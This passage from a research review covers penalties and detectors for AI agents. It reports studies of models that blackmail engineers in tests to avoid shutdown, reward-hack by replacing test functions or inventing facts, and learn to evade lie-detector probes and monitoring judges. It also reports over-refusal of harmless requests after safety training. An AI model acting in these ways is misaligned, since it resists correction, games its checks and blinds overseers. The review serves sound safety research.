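Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to adjust the penalty weights while the agent is in use. A flat ban, such as one on overwriting tests, is easier to enforce in principle, because a large enough weight makes the penalty for any detected violation exceed the reward gained from it.

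### Setting limits for language models

Developers often train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method that works on groups of responses to the same prompt. It divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards within the group. Girgis and de Schaetzen (2026) found in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that this division interferes with the Lagrangian method if the program adds the reward and penalties together before dividing. Changing the weight of one constraint then also changes the influence of the reward and the other constraints.

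*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows how dividing differences in reward by their spread can cancel a penalty completely. Han trained a small model that answers questions about images, and a second model scored each response. On a harmful prompt, the reward was 1 − p, where p was the estimated probability that the response gave harmful help. A penalty with weight λ changed the reward to 1 − (1 + λ)p. This multiplied both the differences in reward between responses and their spread by 1 + λ, so the division removed that factor. The weight rose above 3 without reducing harm. Normalizing the reward and the penalty separately fixed this.

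Errors in the scorer caused another problem. Han set limits of 10% on harmful responses and 10% on refusals of harmless requests. The update rule uses only the scorer's average, so if the scorer overstates the true rate by some amount, training settles where the true rate is below the limit by that amount. The scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so the model could meet the limit only with an impossible refusal rate of −6%. The weight on refusals kept rising even though the model refused only about 2% of harmless requests, and this pressure against refusing undermined the limit on harm.

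The same thing would happen to a coding agent if the cheating detector had a false positive rate of 2% and the limit on measured cheating were 1%. The measured rate would stay near 2% even if the agent never cheated, so the penalty would keep growing.

Han corrected the scorer using a few hundred labeled responses. On 1,037 adversarial prompts outside the training set, 8.9% of responses were harmful without limits, 7.6% with limits and the uncorrected scorer, and 4.8% with limits and the corrected scorer. On another set of attacks, which hid the harmful intent in specially optimized images, the share of harmful responses fell from 28.9% to 12.8%. It stayed above 10% because training enforces the limit only on the training prompts.

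Developers can also combine a penalty with a mask. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) trained medical agents that could choose only from a list of admissible actions, while adjustable weights enforced the remaining constraints.

### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

All these limits apply to averages. *Saute RL* (2022) also measured the worst cases in a task with a simulated car. Stooke and colleagues' method had an average safety cost of 13.7, compared with 19.9 for an agent trained without any safety measure. But in the worst 1% of cases, the safety cost exceeded 83 with their method, compared with 68 for the agent trained without a safety measure. Another method lowered the average to 1.0 and kept the safety cost at zero in at least 90% of cases, but it still exceeded 39 in the worst 1%.

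A language model never gives any output a probability of exactly zero, because the function that turns its scores into probabilities returns only positive numbers. Suppose training reduces how often an agent overwrites a test from one session in ten to one in 10,000. A company that runs 50,000 sessions a day should still expect about five overwritten tests a day. This may be acceptable if version control can undo the edit. Otherwise, the company also needs a block.

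### False positives during training

A false alarm in training does more lasting harm than one at runtime, because its effect on the weights remains after developers switch the detector off. The harm is also hard to notice later. For example, an agent that stopped writing tests because it was wrongly penalized for them triggers no more alarms.

The harm from false positives depends on which actions the detector wrongly flags. If a 2% false positive rate is spread evenly, each kind of permitted action loses only 0.02λ on average, which rarely changes what the agent prefers. But if the false positives consist of every edit that adds a new test, each of those edits receives the full penalty λ, and the agent learns to avoid adding tests. Developers should therefore check which kinds of action a detector gets wrong, as well as how many, before they use it for training.

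#### The staircase

Permitted actions can become rarer even if every verdict is correct. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a game in which an agent must walk along a corridor to a staircase and then descend. In the corridor, the "descend" action is invalid and achieves nothing, so each update lowers the action's score. The network uses the same parameters for the corridor and the staircase, so the action's score also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached. When the agent gets there, it hardly ever tries to descend, the only action that would take it further.

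Let s\* be the staircase, a the descend action and n the number of actions, all equally likely at the start. After T training steps without a visit to the staircase,

π_T(a | s\*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

where K is the sum of the amounts by which the steps have lowered the action's score at the staircase. Each step contributes

κ = η × φ(s\*) · E[π(a | s) × |A(s, a)| × φ(s)]

Here η is the step size, φ(s) is the network's internal representation of state s, E is an average over the states the agent visits, and A(s, a) is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average at s. The contribution is large if the network represents the staircase and the corridor similarly, the agent still often tries to descend, and descending is much worse than average. The result holds whether the game ignores invalid actions or penalizes them, but a penalty makes A more negative, which should speed up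 the suppression.

The proof assumes that the representations stay fixed and that the action's score depends linearly on them. Real networks don't satisfy these assumptions exactly, but Zabounidis and colleagues observed the predicted decline. In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames. It stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames, until the agent had reached staircases often enough to relearn the action. In a second game, the probability of opening an adjacent door fell from 9% to below 0.1%.

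Developers often use entropy regularization, which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. This guarantees a penalized action a minimum probability of exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest reward, β the size of the bonus and γ the discount on later rewards. With r_max = 1, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the minimum is e^(−10,000), which is too small to protect the action in practice. A larger bonus raises the minimum but slows learning.

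#### What masks and a validity classifier change

A mask avoids the suppression because the agent never chooses "descend" in the corridor, so no update lowers that action's score. In the experiments, masked agents kept a probability of roughly 50% to 100% for the rare actions in states where they were valid.

But masked agents learned little about when an action was valid. Zabounidis and colleagues compared the network's internal activations in states where an action was valid with those in states where it was not. In masked agents, the correlation between the two sets of activations stayed at about 0.8 or higher, so the network barely distinguished them. Removing the masks sharply lowered the agents' Craftax scores.

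| Training | Score with correct masks | Score without correct masks |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Mask | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and validity classifier | 48.8 | 43.2 |

In the last row, the researchers added a classifier trained to predict from the network's internal representation which actions were valid. Training the classifier also changed that representation, and the correlation fell to about 0.4. When the correct masks were unavailable, the agent used the classifier's predictions as masks. The researchers gave more weight to classification errors that would change the agent's behavior most. When they instead used a standard method for rare classes, the score without correct masks was only 21.2.

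The agent scored 48.8 with correct masks and 43.2 when deployed without them, a loss of about 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues report a loss of 2% because they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the score of the agent that trained without masks. The classifier therefore did not improve on the final score of ordinary unmasked training. With it, however, the agent avoided the long period in which it could hardly descend, and developers can inspect and correct the classifier's predictions. The classifier also needs correct labels during training, which are easier to get in a game than in a programming project.

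A coding agent could develop a similar problem if developers penalized test edits only in repair tasks, where such edits are always wrong. Every penalty would be correct, but the agent might also write tests less often when a programmer asks for them. The effect is probably weaker in a language model, which has already learned a good deal about when people want tests and can read the request. Developers could reduce it further by including tasks that reward the agent for writing tests.

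### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can have a comparable side effect in language models, making them refuse harmless requests. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary requests with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. Afterwards, two models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts and the smallest refused 75%. But the models also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that only sounded harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program.

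As training continued, the model's refusal rates for harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes rose together. Lu and colleagues measured how strongly an update on one prompt affects the response to another, which depends on how similar the model's gradients are for the two prompts. The similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high from the start, and training did not reduce it. Training the model to refuse a harmful prompt therefore also made it more likely to refuse the look-alikes. Early in training, the model even assigned a probability of about 10% to refusing a question about how hurricanes form.

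*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains the same spread through the wording of requests. Harmful requests also contain harmless phrases, and the model learns to refuse in response to some of those phrases.

These models learned by imitating refusals, whereas a penalty lowers the reward for harmful answers, but both updates spread through shared parameters, as in the staircase game. Lu and colleagues reduced the problem by first training the model to represent harmful prompts and their look-alikes differently, much as the validity classifier did for the game agent.

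Developers can also penalize unnecessary refusals directly, as Han did. On 100 harmless requests outside the training set, the refusal rate was 4.0% with both limits and the corrected scorer, compared with 1.3% for standard training. On a larger set of 400, it was at most 2%. Measuring only harmful responses would have missed this small increase.

### How far a correction generalizes

A penalty affects only behavior that appears during training, and developers can't reproduce every situation in which a model might misbehave. Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail largely to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, while in the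 test scenarios it acted on its own.

The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on generated scenarios similar to the test. Each scenario offered the model an unethical way to reach its goal, and in the roughly 10,000 training transcripts, the model didn't take it. The average misbehavior rate on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the transcripts also included the model's ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. However, training on these scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

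Another set of transcripts generalized better. In these, Claude advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, and it did not use tools or act on its own. With 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of about 85 million, this training matched the best result on the original tests and did best on the overall audit measure. The quality of the advice was essential, since the misbehavior rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude revised its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles.

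Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate transcripts, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. A penalty is probably closest to the weakest version, because it lowers the reward without any explanation of what was wrong with the action, but the study did not test this directly.

Training on cases similar to a test also makes the test less useful as a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios similar to a blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. A developer who penalizes an agent for overwriting tests should therefore also measure related behavior that the penalty didn't cover, such as deleting a failing check or reporting success without running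 the tests.

More varied training can help. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more complex instructions to ordinary safety conversations used in reinforcement learning. The model never needed the tools, but its behavior on the test scenarios improved faster than it did with the ordinary conversations alone.

### The cost of leaving a behavior uncorrected

Leaving a behavior unpenalized is risky too. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that when models learned to cheat on coding tasks, they also began to misbehave in unrelated tests (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025).

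Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this with four open models, using programming problems with three known flaws in the scoring. In one version, they described the flaws in the instructions and asked the model not to exploit them. All four models learned to exploit the flaws anyway in most of the training runs.

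The wider effects were less consistent. In that version, the models with the most serious misbehavior had overall misalignment rates of 4% to 6%. In another version, the models learned about the flaws from synthetic documents instead of the instructions. One of them reached 12.8% overall, mostly because it framed a colleague in 65% of trials of a single test. Its rate was not clearly higher than a comparison model's, which was trained on the same tasks without the flaws. In a third version, which combined the documents with the instructions, the largest model became less misaligned after it learned to cheat. A developer can therefore expect uncorrected cheating to persist, but can't reliably predict whether it will spread to other misconduct.

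A stronger model isn't necessarily safer, either. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models to satisfy simulated users, half of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. Larger models exploited these users less when acting as a life coach, but more when giving advice as a general assistant. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so these trends may not hold for current frontier models.

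Even a small amount of uncorrected cheating can affect what a model learns. In *Countdown-Code*, an environment for studying reward hacking, models learned to cheat when only 1% of the examples they imitated contained cheating. Later reinforcement learning strengthened this behavior and spread it to other kinds of task.

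## When a penalty teaches concealment

An agent can avoid a penalty by either giving up the forbidden behavior or hiding it. People who break the law have a similar choice, and economists worked out how punishment affects it long before language models existed.

### Deterrence and avoidance

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time another way. For someone indifferent to risk, only the chance of conviction multiplied by the punishment, expressed in money, matters, so a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine deters as well as a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine. Police and courts are expensive, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. The cheapest policy for such offenders is therefore to catch very few of them and punish them severely.

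Becker also notes a common view that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. If this is true, his model implies that offenders like taking risks, and the argument for rare but severe punishment no longer holds.

The earlier calculation for the invoice agent used the same reasoning. A larger penalty made up for a weak detector, as long as the detector missed violations at random.

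Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, considers offenders who can also spend money or effort on not being caught. The highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best one. Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, show why. If the authorities' effort is fixed, an offender who spends x on avoidance expects to lose

p(x) × s + x

where s is the sanction and p(x) is the chance of being caught, which falls as x rises. The offender keeps spending until one more dollar of avoidance saves only a dollar of expected punishment. With a larger sanction, each reduction in p saves more, so the offender spends more on avoidance.

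Suppose p(x) = 1/(1 + x). With a sanction of 4, the offender does best to spend 1, which cuts the chance of being caught from 100% to 50% and brings the expected loss to 3. With a sanction of 16, the offender does best to spend 3, which cuts the chance of being caught to 25% and brings the expected loss to 7. Quadrupling the sanction still deters, but it only slightly more than doubles the expected loss, and it halves the share of remaining offenses that the authorities detect.

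Higher sanctions can increase crime. In Friehe and Miceli's model, this can happen only if the authorities reduce their effort in response. *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) also finds that harsher punishment can increase crime when offenders can avoid detection. By contrast, making legal alternatives more rewarding reduces both crime and avoidance.

Avoiding detection probably takes less effort for a language model than for a burglar, who has to take precautions at every break-in. A model has to come across an evasive form of the behavior during training, but once training has reinforced that form, using it takes no more effort than using the form the detector catches. The model doesn't have to plan any of this, just as the Road Runner agent did not intend to deceive the Blocker.

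### Training with a lie detector

For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a lie. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer describes the fault, and the lie denies it.

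The experiment simulates reviewers who prefer a lie unless something alerts them to it. A probe checks each response, and a more careful reviewer examines the ones it flags. An undetected lie earns 2, the truth earns 1 and a detected lie earns −1. If the probe catches a share t of the lies, the average reward for lying is

2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is more than 1 only if t is below one third, so a probe that catches half of all lies should be enough to make honesty the better strategy.

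Cundy and Gleave trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, penalizing the lies that a detector caught. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the trained models still lied in response to most questions, often more than 85% of them. One model trained with a 57% catch rate lied in 93% of its responses, even though the expected reward for lying at that rate was only 0.29.

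The formula fails because t is the catch rate for the lies in the dataset, and the model can tell different ones. GRPO is on-policy, so the model trains on responses it has just generated, several for each question. A lie that the probe misses earns more than the truth, so training makes similar wording more likely. As the model shifts toward such wording, the share of its own lies that the probe catches falls toward zero, and the average reward for lying rises toward 2.

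The probe read the original model's activations, not those of the model in training, so the trained model could evade it only by changing what it wrote. The model's lies became more evasive or mixed with partial truths. Almost all of the 57% model's responses scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

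#### Why a high catch rate worked

At catch rates above 90%, training produced mostly honest models. A model trained with a 95% catch rate lied in 8% of its responses.

The likely reason is that GRPO's rewards came from a reward model rather than directly from the probe. The reward model was trained on the labeled examples to predict how much reward a response deserves. If the probe catches 95% of lies, only one lie in 20 goes undetected, so the reward model has few examples from which to learn what undetected lies have in common.

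Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the whole explanation. In one set of runs, the reward model recognized about 35% of undetected lies at a catch rate of 88%, and about 55% at a catch rate of 70%. Between those two catch rates, the share of deceptive responses rose from about 25% to about 90%.

Those runs used a stronger reward model with access to the exact rewards. With it, models became honest only at catch rates above about 75%, compared with about 60% in matching runs with the ordinary one. Better training methods may therefore require better detectors. Larger models might too, but Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

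Catching more lies also meant flagging more truthful answers. The probe caught about 70% of lies with a false positive rate of 0.1% and about 91% with a rate of 1%, but catching more than 99% required a rate above 10%. In the main experiments, a false alarm only wasted the time of a careful reviewer, who would see that the answer was true. In a cheaper variant, the probe's verdict was final, so truthful answers it flagged earned −1. Early results were similar to those of the main experiments at catch rates up to 90%, but above that, deception increased again. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the false alarms taught the reward model what the probe reacted to.

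#### Exploration and staying close to the original model

Cundy and Gleave also used direct preference optimization (DPO) to test how much exploration matters. DPO trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so the model never tries its own answers and can't discover which of its lies go undetected. Under DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates and rose gradually as the catch rate fell. At an 82% catch rate, 15% of responses were lies. DPO therefore reduces the risk of evasion but doesn't guarantee honesty. Developers also often prefer on-policy methods because they usually produce better models.

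Developers can also limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. The quantity that training maximizes then becomes

R − β × D

where R is the reward and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities differ from those of a reference model. A larger β keeps the two closer together. With GRPO and a catch rate of about 70%, β decided the outcome. Below 0.05, around 90% of responses were undetected lies, and as β rose, deception fell toward zero. With a catch rate of about 90%, β mattered much less.

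This protection depends on the reference model, which rarely lied in this experiment; staying close to a dishonest model would preserve its dishonesty. Cundy and Gleave also note that developers now train reasoning models with ever lower values of β, so strong regularization may not be practical for the most capable models.

Random checks would be harder to evade than any probe. If careful reviewers examined a random sample of more than a third of all responses, lying would earn less than honesty however the model worded its answers. A detector is attractive because reviewing that many responses is expensive, but with a detector, the chance of being caught depends on something the model can change.

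The dataset leaves out one common reason for cheating, which is that the agent can't do the task honestly. A coding agent might cheat because it can't repair the code, but in this dataset a truthful answer is as easy to write as a lie.

### Three tasks with a loophole

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on three tasks where honest success is difficult.

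| Task | Reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 for passing all tests, plus 0.5 if the code compiles | The model can replace the function that runs the tests |
| Medical questions | 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer | Agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion earns 0.5 |
| Short biographies | Scores for detail, correctness and writing quality | Detail counts double, so invented facts can raise the total |

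The model learned to exploit all three loopholes without any prompt or earlier training that encouraged it. The researchers ran each arrangement ten times with different random seeds, which change the order of the training examples. The model wrote no reasoning before its answers, so the detectors judged only the answers.

Most of the experiments used the programming task with one of two detectors. The first was a probe trained on examples of deception from other tasks. The second was a language model judge, usually the much larger Qwen3 235B, which received a general description of reward hacking but not of this loophole. A flagged solution normally lost 3 points, as much as a correct solution earned. The researchers counted a run as hacking if successful hacks outnumbered correct solutions, or if the share of correct solutions fell below half its original level.

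With either detector, most runs still ended in hacking. Training with the judge only slightly improved the model's problem solving, and training with the probe slightly worsened it.

#### When hacking pays

To find out how much detector errors mattered, Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors whose errors were random. They took the correct label for each solution and flipped it in a fixed share of cases. With a 90%-accurate detector of this kind, a hack earns 3.5 points and loses 3 of them 90% of the time:

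3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

When hacking began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of the problems. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling, earns another 3 if it succeeds and loses 3 if the detector wrongly flags it:

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest attempts are therefore the better choice. With a 70%-accurate detector, the figures are 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for trying, so hacking is the better choice. The two are equal at an accuracy of 82.5%. More generally, if the model solves a share v of the problems, honest attempts are better only when the detector's accuracy exceeds 1 − v/2.

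The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented hacking and improved the model's performance at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy.

#### Why the same accuracy gave different results

A detector with random errors has the same chance of catching each hack, however the model writes it, but a real detector makes the same mistakes repeatedly. Suppose a detector catches every hack written in one style and none written in another, and 90% of early hacks are in the first style. At first it catches 90% of hacks overall, like the simulated detector. But a hack in the first style earns 0.5, while one in the second earns the full 3.5, so training will favor the second style and the detector's catch rate will fall toward zero.

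The accuracy figures also make the real detectors look better than they were. With a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, a penalty of 3 makes hacking unprofitable only if

t − f > 1 − v

which is 0.65 at a solve rate of 35%. On a benchmark of hacked and honest solutions, the judge was 86% accurate, but it caught only 67% of hacks and flagged 3.5% of honest solutions, a difference of 0.64. The probe was 76% accurate, with a difference of only 0.41. The 90%-accurate random detector had a difference of 0.8. So the judge's penalty was borderline and the probe's was too small even before the model adapted. Evasion can't be the only reason that these penalties failed, and the better evidence for it is how the detectors changed during training.

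#### How the probe and the judge lost accuracy

A model can evade a probe in two ways. In semantic evasion, it writes text that the probe would have misjudged before training. In representation evasion, its internal activations change so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. Wong and colleagues distinguished the two by comparing the probe's scores on the original and trained models' activations.

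Semantic evasion came first. Representation evasion followed once hacking had become common, and it occurred mainly in the layer that the probe read and one nearby layer. The model had no access to the probe or its scores, so an ordinary reward penalty was enough to cause the change.

Persuasive presentation could mislead the judge. The hacks it missed were more likely than those it caught to include explanations or comments that made the replaced tests look legitimate. The share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% in unmonitored runs to 29% in runs with the judge. Each of these features correlated only weakly with the judge's errors, so none explains the evasion alone.

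Judges that had played no part in training lost accuracy too. In the first three runs with Qwen3 235B as the training judge, its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, while that of three other judges fell by 34, 33 and 30 points. Part of this drop may come from the larger share of hacks late in training, since the judges are worse at catching hacks than at recognizing honest solutions. But two of the three had caught 84% and 87% of hacks on the benchmark, so the larger share of hacks could explain only a few points of their losses. The sample is small, and the confidence intervals run from about 12 to 51 points.

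Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate detector out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one used in training. A second language model judge may be a weak check on the first, because both can miss the same things.

Training worked better with more capable judges. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were almost equally accurate on the benchmark, at about 85% and 86%, but models trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

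### Proportional penalties, thresholds and screening

Wong and colleagues compared three ways of using a detector's score. A proportional penalty grows with the score. A threshold penalty deducts a fixed amount once the score passes a limit. Screening drops flagged responses from training, so they are neither rewarded nor punished.

| Method | What training learns from the detector | Main result |
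|---|---|---|
| Proportional penalty | Any reduction in the score raises the reward | Suppressed hacking most, but carried the highest risk of evasion and collapse |
| Threshold penalty | Only getting below the limit raises the reward | Results depended on the size of the penalty and the threshold |
| Screening | A flagged response has no direct effect on the weights | Stopped representation evasion of probes, but not all hacking |

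The researchers measured the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps of training. When it was larger, fewer runs ended in hacking (a correlation of −0.65). Larger penalties also went with more representation evasion, as measured by probes, though this link was weaker (a correlation of magnitude 0.24). When penalties were small or infrequent, the model hacked without first developing evasion and occasionally lost reward.

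When the proportional penalty was twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed, meaning the model stopped trying to solve the problems and produced empty, trivial or garbled responses. A proportional penalty lowers the reward for nearly every response, including honest ones that fail. If most honest attempts receive a negative total reward, a useless response with a low detector score gets a higher one, and training reinforces it. Collapses were rare overall (12 of 670 runs), and two of them came from a different reward scheme rather than from a detector.

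Screening gives the model no reward for lowering a flagged response's score, which is probably why the activations didn't shift. But hacks the probe missed still earned full reward, so semantic evasion continued. With judges, screening had no advantage over penalties.

Screening can fail even with perfect labels. When Wong and colleagues removed every successful hack from training, four of ten runs still ended in hacking. They labeled a solution a hack only if it replaced the test function and failed the real tests. Correct solutions that also replaced the function stayed in training and earned full reward, so the model kept learning to replace it. Penalizing the replacement itself would have discouraged this.

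#### Evasion without any visible hacking

In one run, the researchers set the probe's threshold so low that it flagged about 60% of responses at first. The model never started hacking, so all of these were false alarms. By the end of training, the probe flagged almost nothing. A developer who looked only at the model's answers would have considered the run a success.

But the model's activations had changed. The probe's catch rate on stored examples of hacks from other runs had fallen from 89% to 48%. Penalizing honest responses had damaged the probe almost as if the model had been hiding something. If the model began to hack later, the probe would miss about half of the hacks.

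### Easier problems and improved set-ups

The results of these experiments closely parallel Nussim and Tabbach's point about legal alternatives. The model initially solved 20% of the standard training problems, which were hard. On an easier set, where it solved 49%, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the hard set. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training hardly changed the results, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking.

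By the earlier inequality, a higher solve rate lowers the detection needed to make hacking unprofitable. At a solve rate of 49%, the gap between true and false positive rates has to exceed 0.51 instead of 0.65. Easier problems also give the model more correct solutions to learn from before it discovers the loophole.

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the other two tasks. They lowered the detectors' thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a more capable judge for the penalties, and switched the probe from penalties to screening.

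On the medical task, these changes cut the rate of hacking by about 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, compared with unmonitored training. Both methods reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss in performance. At its new threshold, the probe caught 75% of hacks on the benchmark but also flagged 48% of honest answers. These false alarms were tolerable with screening because it removed flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them.

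On the biographies, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points, almost eliminating it, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of hacks on the benchmark but only about 30% of those that appeared during training.

Removing the loophole from the reward worked better than penalizing the model for exploiting it, even with the improved judge. After training without the loophole, the reference text supported 49% of the model's claims about its subjects. With the loophole, the figure was 32% with the improved judge and 11% without any detector. It was 23% before training.

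All these results come from one small model that did not reason before answering, on tasks whose loopholes the researchers fully understood. Larger models may find evasions this one could not. They may also solve more problems honestly, so they would have less to gain from cheating.

### When penalties produced real compliance

Two other experiments from autumn 2026 had more success with the same general approach. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter coding model with a detector that reads its activations. A strong penalty cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. The model kept producing honest, correct solutions, and the detector stayed accurate as the model changed.

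Unlike Wong and colleagues' ordinary probe, this detector was trained on about 133,000 attempts by the same model at the same kind of task. The labels also marked every attempted shortcut, including failed ones, which avoids the flaw that undermined screening with perfect labels. Jiang and colleagues report that a detector limited to the visible text can be evaded once it is used in training. But their model cheated because its instructions allowed it to. Under neutral instructions, shortcuts appeared in only 0.9% of attempts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a penalty can remove encouraged cheating than of what happens when a model discovers cheating for itself.

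Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, prepared their detector before the model started to cheat. They had another language model write examples of hacking and honest work, and trained the detector on the original model's activations as it processed those examples. They then used the detector to guide reinforcement learning in the coding environment that Golechha and colleagues had built. Hacking stayed near zero even when training ran twice as long as usual, and the model solved more problems honestly than it did without guidance.

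Wong and colleagues found something similar with a probe trained on hacks from three of their own runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe, it prevented hacking completely and the activations didn't shift. In seven new runs it also suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted about as much as with the ordinary probe. So a specialized detector can suppress hacking and still become less useful for later monitoring.

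In all these cases, the developers knew in advance what the cheating would look like. That is realistic for overwritten tests but not for a loophole nobody has noticed. Penalties worked in these cases when three conditions were all met. First, the detector caught enough of every form of cheating the model was likely to try, not just a high share of the examples collected beforehand. Second, honest work earned more reward than cheating, after allowing for false alarms. Third, the model had little opportunity or incentive to look for cheating the detector would miss, either because the detector's errors had no pattern it could exploit or because training kept it close to an honest starting point.

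A penalty on the invoice agent would fail the first condition if the detector checked only the test files. The developers could check for this by running unseen tests on the agent's solutions throughout training and keeping the results out of the reward. If the detector's alarms fell to zero while the unseen tests kept failing, someone would have to read the code to tell whether the agent was cheating in a way the detector missed or was unable to fix the bug.

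## How people respond to removal, hiding and warnings online

Social media companies were blocking, hiding and penalizing posts long before anyone had to enforce rules on AI agents, and their methods correspond roughly to those for agents. These methods affect so many people that researchers can measure fairly precisely what people do next.

| Measure online | What the author notices | Closest response to an agent |
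|---|---|---|
| The site refuses to accept a post | The refusal, usually with a reason | Block |
| The post waits until a moderator approves it | A delay, and perhaps a rejection | Approval |
| The site hides the post or shows it to fewer people | Usually nothing | Partly a block, partly a log |
| The site deletes the post and warns or suspends the author | The deletion and the warning | Penalty |

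Hiding a post has no exact counterpart among the ways to enforce rules on AI agents. Like a block, it prevents most of the post's effect, but it gives the author no more feedback than an agent gets when its action is logged.

### Deleting a comment and warning its author

Facebook uses a classifier that scores each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the rules on violence and incitement. If the score passes one threshold, Facebook hides the comment, and readers see it only if they choose to view all comments. If the score passes a higher threshold, Facebook immediately deletes the comment and sends the author a warning. If the author had recently broken the rules before, Facebook also blocks them from posting for a day.

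*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) examined 412 million Facebook comments by 1.3 million American users in the summer of 2022. It compared users whose comments scored just above the threshold for a response from Facebook with users whose comments scored just below it. The two sets of comments are almost the same, so a sudden change in users' later behavior at the threshold should come from Facebook's response. Comparing people who write violent comments with people who don't wouldn't show what deletion does, because the two groups already differ.

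The threshold is not a perfect switch. Facebook deletes some comments below it, for example after a user reports them, and leaves up some above it. The researchers therefore calculated

effect of deletion = jump in later behavior / jump in the chance of deletion

Suppose crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20% to 70%, and authors just above it go on to write 0.06 fewer violent comments on average than those just below it. The estimated effect of a deletion is then 0.06 / 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violent comments.

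The table shows results and 95% confidence intervals for authors with no recent violations. The measure of rule-breaking is Facebook's later hiding and deletion of an author's comments.

| Response | Follow-up | Change in posts and comments | Change in comments hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and warning | 7 days | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) |
| Deletion and warning | 28 days | −1.99 (−10.12 to 6.14) | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) |
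| Hiding | 7 days | −0.57 (−1.41 to 0.27) | 0.007 (−0.011 to 0.026) |
| Hiding | 28 days | −0.35 (−6.11 to 5.41) | 0.032 (−0.007 to 0.071) |

In the first week, people whose comments fell just below the deletion threshold wrote an average of about 13 comments each, and Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 comments per person. Compared with that baseline, deletion with a warning cut rule-breaking by about half and commenting by about a third. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that it deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting, because the drop in comments faded over the following weeks. However, the 28-day estimate for comments is so uncertain that a lasting drop is also possible. The effect on rule-breaking lasted but probably weakened, since about 60% of the four-week reduction came in the first week.

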